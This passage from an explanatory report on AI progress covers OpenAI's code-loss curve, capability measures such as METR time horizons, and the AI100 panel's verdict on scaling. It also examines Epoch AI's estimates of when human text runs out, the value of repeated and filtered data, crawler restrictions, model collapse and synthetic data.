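Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens (an invented figure). A model that predicts the code as well as before has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its average rises from 0.91 to 0.96. This could hide a real improvement of 0.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The flat stretch would then be partly due to the tokenizer, and the acceleration would be smaller than it looks. But a change made in 2024 cannot explain a fall that began in 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division,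 suggests reporting the loss in bits per byte, which divides by the length of the raw text and so does not depend on the tokenizer.

OpenAI also concedes that it holds out only a small amount of data, which makes each score noisy. Every model is scored on the same sample, so much of the noise should cancel when comparing two models, and a steep fall in loss across several models in a row is unlikely to be chance. A more serious worry is that the sample contains only code. Loss on one kind of text does not necessarily carry over to others, which is why Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 546 separate domains of English and code. A developer can lower its loss on code by training on more code, and Raschka lists the amount of code in the training mix among the unglamorous decisions that may still yield gains. Some of the fall in 2026 could therefore come from a shift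 towards code, with less improvement on other text. OpenAI's published series cannot distinguish this from a general improvement.

Raschka reads the series as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but would still like to see it plotted against training compute instead of dates. A chart against dates mixes the effects of larger runs and better methods. OpenAI has not released the compute figures, but the formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much compute the fall might have required. This estimate requires assuming that the corrected compute exponent of about 0.18 applies to OpenAI's code, which is a large assumption because the exponent comes from a different kind of text. The table shows how much more effective compute a developer would need to go from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms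 and data.

| Assumed floor (irreducible loss) | Effective compute needed, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 13 times |
| 0.6 | About 40 times |
| 0.65 | About 120 times |

Unless the floor is above about 0.64, a scale-up smaller than the hundredfold steps between earlier GPTs, spread over more than three years, would be enough to explain all the improvement since GPT-4. The figures don't require a steeper scaling law or a new architecture, but they don't rule them out.

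The last objection is that the measurements come from one company, OpenAI, testing its own models. Microsoft has since run its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test code, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. Suleyman places this close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 releases. This result shows that a second developer can reach OpenAI's recent level, but a single point cannot confirm the bend in the curve. Anthropic's curve covers a longer period, but METR warns against comparing it directly with OpenAI's because the two companies used different data.

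### Rising ability on a flat loss

The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the models became much more capable. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-5.2 Pro about 155. The best score from any developer rose from 144.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 158.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in the eleven months to March 2026.

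METR's time horizons show the change more concretely. A model's time horizon is the time a human programmer would need for the longest software tasks the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the estimates below, except the figure for GPT-5.2, which follows from his remark that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled it.

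| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the horizon grew about 90-fold, which is a doubling roughly every five months.

Log-perplexity scores one token at a time, and the text before that token is always correct because a person wrote it or at least approved it. On a task that takes hours, a model has to build on its own earlier output, notice its mistakes and recover from them. A base model's loss does not measure these skills, but reinforcement learning trains them directly. Techkoll reports that Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on measures such as Epoch's index but almost no change in loss.

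The timing fits this explanation. Epoch AI finds that progress on its index sped up around the time reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning, and METR's time horizons show a similar 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024. Epoch AI separately tested four measures for a change of pace and found that three had accelerated. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. It also cautions that about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models is too little to detect a change reliably.

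AI companies seem to have sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, splits Epoch's index by developer and finds that OpenAI's models accounted for the 2024 acceleration, while Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025. In each case the rate roughly doubled once and then held steady. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning later. METR's investigators explain Anthropic's speed-up differently. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they studied the company from the inside and estimated that its capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They also estimated that AI systems doing research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic had parts of the evidence removed from the public version, so outsiders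 cannot fully check the analysis.

The pattern reversed in 2026, when loss began to fall steeply but neither Epoch's index nor METR's capability index showed a matching break. In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible explanation. They think models differ in the quality of the base model and in how well they use a long output. Both indices let models write as much as they like, so progress in either respect raises the score. OpenAI's gains may have come mostly from better use of output in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, while the combined rate of progress stayed about the same. The note is preliminary, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

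If this explanation is right, progress can continue at the same pace when pretraining stalls, as long as another source of gains makes up for it. But if that other source is fading when pretraining revives, progress may not speed up, and OpenAI would have needed loss to fall much faster just to keep its old pace.

Ability is also hard to measure. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving too few failures to set a precise upper bound. Lee concludes that nobody can say whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) judged in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure even as they improved.

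Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that long time horizons carry over to real work at all. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, whereas work inside companies is less clear-cut. He points to data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI, where models handle much shorter tasks than METR's chart would suggest. The length of tasks that OpenAI's models could complete inside the company at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. These data are stronger evidence about how quickly the benefits arrive than about saturation, since the time horizon was still growing.

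### The AI100 verdict

Twelve days before OpenAI published its losses, an expert panel reached a more pessimistic conclusion about scaling. The panel was convened by the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the twelve-member 2026 panel, which included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but judges that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

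Some of this agrees with the record. Much of the progress in 2024 and 2025 came from giving models more time to reason, and OpenAI attributes its falling loss to research as well as compute. The preference for smaller models fits 2026 less well than 2025, when GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. The panel itself wrote that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it."

However, the panel bases its argument on the supply of data and the price of compute, and loss curves are not enough to judge either. Loss can keep falling while a developer uses up the last good text it can find, or while each improvement costs several times as much as the one before.

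## How much text exists and what reusing it is worth

Epoch AI has twice estimated when developers will run out of human-written text. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that high-quality English text would run out around 2024 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), moved the main date to 2028.

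Two findings account for most of the change. The 2022 estimate of about 10 trillion tokens treated high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Researchers also found that a model can learn from the same text several times, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

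### From web pages to usable tokens

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues give the full calculation in a paper they first posted in 2022 and later rewrote. They use the size of Google's index as a proxy for the part of the web that search engines can reach, and they take the average amount of text per page from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Range |
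|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Raw tokens on the indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion |
| Share good enough for training | None given | 10 to 40 per cent |
| Gain from repeated use | None given | Up to 5 times |
| Usable stock | 300 trillion | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion |

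Multiplying the central figures for pages, bytes and tokens gives about 440 trillion raw tokens. The published figure of 510 trillion is higher because it comes from a simulation that draws each quantity from its range. Villalobos and colleagues then adjust for how much of the text is usable and for the gain from using it repeatedly. If 20 per cent of the raw text were usable and repeated use tripled its effective size, for example, the stock would be about 300 trillion tokens.

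Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages. The method Epoch borrowed suggests that Google's index has hardly grown in a decade, which Villalobos and colleagues find hard to believe because people keep creating new pages. They settle on growth of 0 to 10 per cent a year. The exact rate matters little, because growth of 20 per cent a year for ten years would leave about 2.5 times as much text as growth of 10 per cent, and demand for training text grows by nearly that factor in a single year.

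Epoch's central estimate of 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl alone, with a range of 100 to 260 trillion, may be low. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a version of the archive that stops before 2023 and already holds 240 trillion tokens, although some of that is duplicate text.

People also write far more than search engines can index. Villalobos and colleagues estimate from the user statistics of large platforms that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024 alone, and that the whole web, including closed platforms and messaging services, holds about 3,100 trillion. Using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use it all, because much of this text is private, its quality is probably lower, and competing companies control it.

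### When demand meets the stock

To estimate demand for training text, Villalobos and colleagues looked at about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Training datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. They combined this trend with a second projection of demand, which is based on how fast training compute can grow and slows after about 2030. In the median forecast, demand reaches the stock of text in 2028, with an 80 per cent chance that this happens between 2026 and 2032. A training run would then use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

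The date is easy to reproduce from one model. Meta reported training Llama 3, released in spring 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. The usable stock of 300 trillion tokens is 20 times as large. At 2.4-fold growth a year, demand grows 20-fold in ln 20 / ln 2.4 = 3.4 years, so it reaches the stock in autumn 2027. Epoch AI has since estimated that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, which brings the date forward by more than a year. The table repeats the calculation for the low and high ends of Epoch's range.

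| Usable stock | Demand grows 2.4-fold a year | Demand grows 3.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | Mid-2026 | Autumn 2025 |
| 300 trillion tokens | Autumn 2027 | Summer 2026 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | Early 2029 | Mid-2027 |

A tenfold difference in the stock of text changes the date it runs out by less than three years, because demand grows exponentially. For the same reason, a new source of text delays that date only slightly unless the source is enormous or keeps growing.

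Overtraining, which means training small models on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio so that they take less compute to run, also brings forward the date when the text runs out. Training compute C is about 6ND for N parameters and D tokens, so a model trained on r tokens per parameter uses D = √(rC/6) tokens. For the same compute, raising r fivefold multiplies the demand for text by √5, or about 2.2, which brings the date forward by about a year. Villalobos and colleagues found the same shift, from 2028 to 2027, and calculated that overtraining by a factor of 100 would have used up the stock in 2025. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was already overtrained by a factor of 10.

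More recent figures suggest the problem is closer. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest pretraining runs, based on 2025 figures for xAI. They give a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter for DeepSeek V4, a 2026 Chinese model. The next table shows how many tokens a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would process at different ratios, and how long demand would then take to reach 300 trillion tokens at 2.4-fold growth.

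| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens processed | Time until demand reaches 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla ratio) | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 100 | 910 billion | 91 trillion | 1.4 years |
| 600 (DeepSeek V4 ratio) | 370 billion | 224 trillion | 4 months |
| 2,000 | 200 billion | 408 trillion | Already past |

The bottom row may describe some real models. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained, because developers want to save compute in reinforcement learning and everyday use, but they give no source for the figure. If they are right, the largest developers had reached Epoch's central estimate of the stock by 2025.

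### Has the projection held?

The 2022 forecast did not hold, since developers kept finding more good text after 2024, though some people in the industry spoke as if it had. Fortune (2025) reported Elon Musk's claim that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and had done so "basically last year". He offered no figures. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects both his claim and Sutskever's that the world has reached "peak data", because developers built almost all of their models on text from the public web and left a great deal of other data untouched.

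The window in the 2024 forecast has only just begun, and outsiders cannot check the forecast directly because developers of the largest closed models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, have not disclosed how much text they used. The indirect evidence is mixed. OpenAI's loss on code fell steeply during 2026, which would be surprising if the company had run out of useful text. But the loss could have fallen the same way if the company had run out of human text and made up the difference with synthetic data or better methods.

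Epoch's 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, still lists data availability among the potential obstacles to continued scaling. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the largest training runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030. Even at the Chinchilla ratio, a run of that size would process about 580 trillion tokens, nearly twice Epoch's central estimate of the stock of usable text.

Training on the whole stock of text would not stop progress at once. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if the text stayed fixed at 300 trillion tokens, adding parameters could still improve models as much as increasing compute about a hundredfold with text growing to match. In 2022 they estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040, based on a poll of colleagues.

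### What a repeated token is worth

Epoch's estimate credits repeated use with at most a fivefold gain, and that number rests on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. They trained over 400 models, of up to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens, reusing the same text for as many as 1,500 passes. Their formula replaces the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number, the effective data D′:

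D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, one less than the number of passes. R\* is a constant, with a best fit of 15.4, that sets how fast repeated text loses its value. The formula follows from assuming that each time a model reads a token, it learns a fixed share of what is left to learn from it. Here that share is about 6 per cent, so each pass is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before.

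The table applies the formula.

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh passes | Value of the last pass | Average value of a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 15.8 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 0 | 0 |

Training a model on the same text four times is nearly as good as training it once on four times as much text. In the largest test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Fifty passes take 50 times the compute of one pass, but help only about as much as one pass over 16 times as much text.

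Under this formula, Epoch's fivefold gain takes between five and six passes, and 16 passes would roughly double that gain, which would postpone the date by less than a year. Reuse also lowers the level at which the loss plateaus for a fixed amount of text. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, four passes would lower it from 1.892 to about 1.863, and unlimited passes to about 1.844.

The formula's main weakness is its assumption that extra passes can become worthless but never harmful. When fitting it, Muennighoff and colleagues excluded runs in which too many passes had made the model worse, and they note that the formula badly underestimates the loss of models trained for 44 passes. They expected better regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training text) to prevent this damage.

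Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text directly instead of inferring it from a fitted formula. They trained models of each size on different amounts of fresh text, then found how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a run with repeats. A second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text. Repeats fell to half the value of fresh text, on average, after four or five passes at ratios of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300. The older formula puts that point at about 25 passes.

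Their second measure is the extra loss that repetition causes compared with a run on entirely fresh text. It depends almost entirely on one quantity, z, which is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter:

extra loss ≈ 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte

Suppose a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter in total, in four passes over 5 unique tokens per parameter. Then z is 3/5, and the extra loss is about 0.01 bits per byte. If the same total comes from 16 passes over 1.25 unique tokens per parameter, z rises to 12 and the extra loss to 0.29, or about 0.8 in log-perplexity if a token is four bytes long. If 16 passes instead total 300 tokens per parameter, z is 0.8 and the extra loss is less than 0.02. Text can therefore be repeated much more when overtraining a model, which partly offsets the extra tokens that overtraining requires.

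Larger models, however, gain less from repeated text when the amount of text is fixed. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew in proportion to model size, the best number of passes over web text stayed near four. If the world's text is a fixed stock and models keep growing, frontier developers are closer to the fixed-text case, and today's gain from reuse would shrink with each larger model.

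Repeating training data does harm sooner with code than with prose. A small model trained on code got worse well before 16 passes, while the same model trained on books did not. Training on each portion of text many times in a row also raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing out the repeats. Chai and Xiong's exact constants may not hold for frontier systems, because their largest model had 2 billion parameters and they trained without weight decay, a common form of regularisation that reduces the damage from repetition.

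The decay constant also depends on how a model learns. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same formula to compare next-token predictors with diffusion language models, which learn to restore missing tokens. It reports that the diffusion models do better when text is scarce.

### A little good text many times, or all of it once

A developer who is short of text can train repeatedly on a small, carefully filtered corpus or include lower-quality text. Mohri and colleagues tested this choice on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They trained models on the whole sample and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 per cent of the tokens. They did not limit the number of passes, so the test measured the best result possible with each version, regardless of how much training it took.

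Small models did better on filtered text. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered sample looked unlikely ever to catch up with those trained on most of the filtered ones. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample gave better results after enough training, and this happened earlier in larger models. Large models learned even from text with its words in random order, probably because the shuffled pages still showed which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough spare capacity to keep bad text from interfering with what it learns from good text.

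The amount of training required for unfiltered text to beat filtered text grows quickly with the size of the corpus. With a billion-parameter model, it took one pass over the 670-million-token sample, about three over a sample of 2 billion and about ten over one of 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ operations for the raw archive to beat RefinedWeb, a widely used filtering recipe that keeps 13 per cent of the text. That is 2,000 times the largest run they cite and ten times the forecast for 2030. Filtering will therefore remain worthwhile for several years, though lighter filters should overtake stricter ones well before unfiltered text does.

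An experiment in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also supports this. Keeping only the best 3 per cent of the text gave the most accurate models at small compute budgets, but the most effective filtering became progressively lighter as compute grew. These models trained on their text only once, so the advantage of lighter filtering at scale does not come only from avoiding repetition. The shift toward lighter filtering was much slower when model size was fixed and only the number of training tokens grew, as in overtraining.

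A developer that both filters its data strictly and overtrains its model has to repeat the data so many times that further repeats add little. The open corpus DCLM-Baseline contains about 3.8 trillion tokens after filtering. A run that processes 224 trillion tokens, as in the DeepSeek row above, would have to read it 59 times. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, those readings would be equivalent to about 61 trillion fresh tokens, and Chai and Xiong's results suggest that the true figure could be lower. Patel and Han make the same argument against aggressive filtering for frontier models.

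Epoch's estimate that 10 to 40 per cent of the web is good enough to train on reflects the filters that worked best for models of the early 2020s. Given these results, that share should rise as compute grows. If developers could eventually use the whole web, the stock would be 2.5 to 10 times as large. With training data use growing 2.4-fold a year, that would postpone exhaustion by 1 to 2.6 years.

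### Websites that block crawlers

Text on the web may still be unavailable for training. A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from some or all of the site, but compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that in less than a year robots.txt files had come to restrict about 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, a large corpus of cleaned web text, and in other major corpora. The sites' terms of service restricted nearly 45 per cent in some form.

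If developers respected only the robots.txt restrictions, they would run out of text a few weeks sooner. Losing all 45 per cent would cut Epoch's stock from 300 trillion to 165 trillion tokens, and they would run out about eight months sooner. Quality could suffer more than quantity, because news sites and forums are among the most likely to restrict access, which would leave older and less varied text. Several publishers have accused AI developers of ignoring robots.txt, though *Consent in Crisis* could not confirm this. Some developers may treat crawling for training differently from fetching a page to answer a user's question.

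The restrictions have continued to spread. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the sites behind CommonPool, a collection of images and captions taken from Common Crawl, and found Common Crawl's own crawler named in 353,000 robots.txt files. Common Crawl respects such files, so the owners probably added the restriction after the archive had copied their pages. Blocking a crawler does not remove text already archived, so the restrictions mostly limit access to new writing and give developers with an old copy of the web an advantage over newcomers.

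### Languages and fields that are already short of data

Text is already scarce for most languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that a typical filtered web corpus contains only about 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian, 1/150,000 as much as Llama 3's training text. At the Chinchilla ratio, that is enough for a model with a few million parameters. They found that repeated passes and a much larger model could cut the loss by more than half, but the best result took 20 to 60 times as many passes and parameters and about 7,000 times the compute. According to their formula, repeating 100 million tokens can never be worth more than training on about 1.6 billion new ones.

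German has far more text than Basque but much less than English. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), models trained for well over four passes on a small, information-dense German corpus beat models trained only on new, randomly chosen text. Larger models also seemed able to benefit from longer repetition, whereas Chai and Xiong found that larger models tolerate fewer passes over the same text. The German experiments measured benchmark scores, while Chai and Xiong measured loss on unseen text, so a model could do well on the first while getting worse on the second. Under Mohri and colleagues' account, the German models were also small enough to benefit from filtering.

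Robotics has no archive like the web, because people have posted text online for decades but have rarely posted records of how a robot arm moved and what it touched. Researchers have to collect most of that data by operating robots, so the number of robots and the hours they run limit the supply.

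## Substitutes for new human text

A developer who runs short of human text can train on model-written text, select more carefully from the text it already has, use other records such as video and private archives, or let a model practise on tasks that a program can grade. Some of these give the model new information, while others only make existing information easier to learn. Making information easier to learn saves compute and can lower the loss at which training on a fixed stock of text plateaus, but only until the model has learned everything the text contains.

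### Rewriting text, and generating then checking it

Synthetic data is training text that a model has written or rewritten. In rewriting, a model restates an existing document in another form, such as a textbook passage or a list of questions and answers. For example, if an article says that a bridge opened in 1932, four years after work began, the rewritten version might include the question of when work began, with the answer 1928. A real model may learn that date more reliably when it is stated outright, although a perfect learner would gain nothing because the article already implies it. The rewriting model can add facts from its own training or introduce mistakes, but it cannot add facts that neither it nor the article contained.

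A model can also write many candidate solutions to a problem, with a program keeping only those that pass a test. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, picking out the correct one takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information, which come from the checker rather than the model. The checker might use an answer key, run software tests or apply the rules of logic. Synthetic mathematics and code can therefore teach a model something new in a way that synthetic essays usually cannot, since no program can check whether an essay is right. However, a program that checks only the final answer also accepts faulty reasoning that happened to reach it.

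### Model collapse

Training on unchecked model output can make models worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed this by training a series of models. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) describes their procedure, in which each model was trained only on the output of the one before. Over several rounds, the rare parts of the original data disappeared.

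*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* simulates a very simple version, in which the "model" is a single probability that each generation re-estimates from 100 samples. An outcome with a true probability of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 samples. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. More common outcomes are less likely to disappear at first, but the random errors still add up. By calculation, the variety in the data, measured as p(1 − p) for an outcome of probability p, shrinks by an average of 1 per cent a round, so half is gone after 69 rounds. The end point is what *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse, where a model puts all its probability on one token.

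Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that this design throws away the real data after the first round, which developers don't have to do. If each round's output is added to the existing data instead of replacing it, the error stays bounded. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that numerous studies have found the same.

To see why, suppose each model only estimates an average from a batch of measurements, and the first model's expected squared error is 1. If each new batch replaces the last, every round adds another 1 to the error. If all the batches are kept, round t adds only 1/t², because the new batch makes up only 1/t of the data.

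| Models trained in sequence | Error if new output replaces the data | Error if new output joins the data | Error from the real data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.64 | 1 |

Keeping the real data prevents the error from growing without limit, but the estimate never gets better than the one from the real data alone, because unchecked output adds no information here. The hundredth model has a hundred times as much data as the first and is 63 per cent worse.

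Later work has mostly studied how much real data is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a proof that the damage is bounded as long as a non-negligible share of the data stays real and the retraining process is stable. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as collapse, since a bounded error rules out steady degradation but doesn't mean that more data will keep reducing the error.

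Developers who generate no synthetic text can still end up training on it, because other people publish it online. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, cites an estimate that AI systems have written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), from Microsoft's AI division, describes pretraining a model on 30 trillion tokens, adding no synthetic text and trying to remove AI-generated pages from the collected data. In Microsoft's own tests, the model is competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model from Anthropic. A developer can therefore pretrain a strong model on 30 trillion tokens without synthetic text, but this is little evidence that the same approach would work for a developer who wants ten times as much text.

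Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. Mixing real and synthetic text can speed up training, sometimes by a factor of five to ten, but the resulting models are no better than those trained on real text, as one would expect if the synthetic text mainly made existing information easier to learn. Purely synthetic training has shown promise for small models and narrow tasks such as writing code, but the gains have not carried over to large general-purpose models. These findings rest on published research, and frontier developers keep most of their training methods private. Patel and Han think the large laboratories obviously use synthetic data widely, but did not test how well it works.

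### Choosing the most useful examples

Curation means selecting, cleaning and deduplicating existing data. Loss falls slowly as data grows partly because most new examples repeat what the model has already learned. Better selection could in principle change the shape of the curve of loss against data.

A learner might have to find a cut-off between 0 and 1 from numbers labelled as above or below it. With random examples, the range where the cut-off could lie is about 2 divided by the number of examples, so a thousand examples narrow it to about 0.002, and halving it takes another thousand. If the learner can instead choose the number in the middle of the remaining range, every example halves the range, and ten examples narrow it to about 0.001. The error then falls exponentially, which is much faster than any power law.

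Sorscher and colleagues (2022) made a similar argument for neural networks. If a developer can rank examples by how much a model would learn from them, and keeps a smaller share as the collection grows, error can fall faster than a power law in the number of examples used for training. Their experiments were on image classifiers. Ranking text is harder, because a text's usefulness depends on what the model has already learned and on what tasks people will give the model.

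Even perfect selection only saves compute, without adding information to the pool it draws from. To find ten well-placed numbers, the learner needs a pool of about a thousand to choose from, and training on the whole pool would locate the cut-off about as precisely. Selection therefore helps a developer with plenty of text more than one who has already used all the text available.

### Six years of data against six years of models

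Patel and Han measured how much improvements in data have contributed to pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a state-of-the-art published model recipe and public corpus. Each recipe covered the architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and other training choices. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose creators trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model. Patel and Han then trained models with combinations of these recipes and corpora, using up to 10¹⁹ operations.

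The comparison used OLMES scores instead of loss, which would not have been a fair measure because the models had learned from different text. OLMES is a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and runs were repeated with different random starting points to reduce noise. At 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in data between 2019 and 2025 was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in model recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The two hardly depended on each other, since adding their separate effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Together they are equivalent to about 44 times the compute, or a gain of about 1.9-fold a year. The gain from data alone is about 1.5-fold a year.

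The gain from data probably came mainly from better text in the later corpora, not from their larger size. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations trains a model with about 290 million parameters on under 6 billion tokens, which is less text than even OpenWebText contains.

Patel and Han give two reasons why the result may not apply to large models. Small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, whereas large ones can absorb it, as Mohri and colleagues found in their filtering experiments. Microsoft AI has also observed that the apparent benefits of new datasets often shrink as compute grows, so it tests each change on a series of models of increasing size before adopting it. The smallest of these uses 365 million parameters on each token, so Patel and Han's models are probably all smaller than any in the series. Their experiment also used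 about 50 million times less compute than the largest pretraining runs Mohri and colleagues cite.

The other reason is that many changes to models since 2019 kept very large runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking too long, and were not meant to save compute on small runs. An experiment at 10¹⁹ operations doesn't measure whether a change makes a run of 10²⁶ operations possible, so it probably underestimates the value of model research.

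If data was nevertheless the main source of progress, a shortage would slow improvement as well as limit the size of training runs, because, as Patel and Han point out, a developer can only improve a fixed collection so far. They also mention that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt is more optimistic. He thinks AI systems could do much of the work of finding better data, since that work largely consists of training models on different mixtures and comparing the results.

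Stanford HAI gives a more recent example, Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model from the Allen Institute with about 32 billion parameters. HAI credits careful data curation for the model's results, which it calls comparable on several benchmarks to those of xAI's Grok 4, a model it puts at 3 trillion parameters. The comparison is generous to Olmo. In HAI's own chart, Olmo 3 scores 78.1 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and Grok 4 scores 92.7 per cent, so the smaller model got about three times as many answers wrong.

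### Images, video and private records

Images and video contain information that text lacks, such as how a glass tips over or what a corroded pipe looks like, and developers already use them. Meta describes its Muse Spark model as "natively multimodal" in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), meaning that it learns from images and text together. But better visual understanding does not necessarily make a model better at predicting text or code, so images and video may be a weaker substitute for missing text than their volume suggests.

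Companies are also buying access to private collections. Stanford HAI reports that The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to let Amazon train on its articles, that Meta was reportedly holding similar talks with other news organisations by mid-2025, and that drug companies such as Bristol Myers Squibb were pursuing similar deals. Most of these collections are small, and their value lies in facts and skills that appear nowhere else. An archive of 20 million articles of 1,000 tokens each (invented figures) would hold 20 billion tokens, or 1/15,000 of Epoch AI's estimate of usable text.

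### Learning from attempts at checkable tasks

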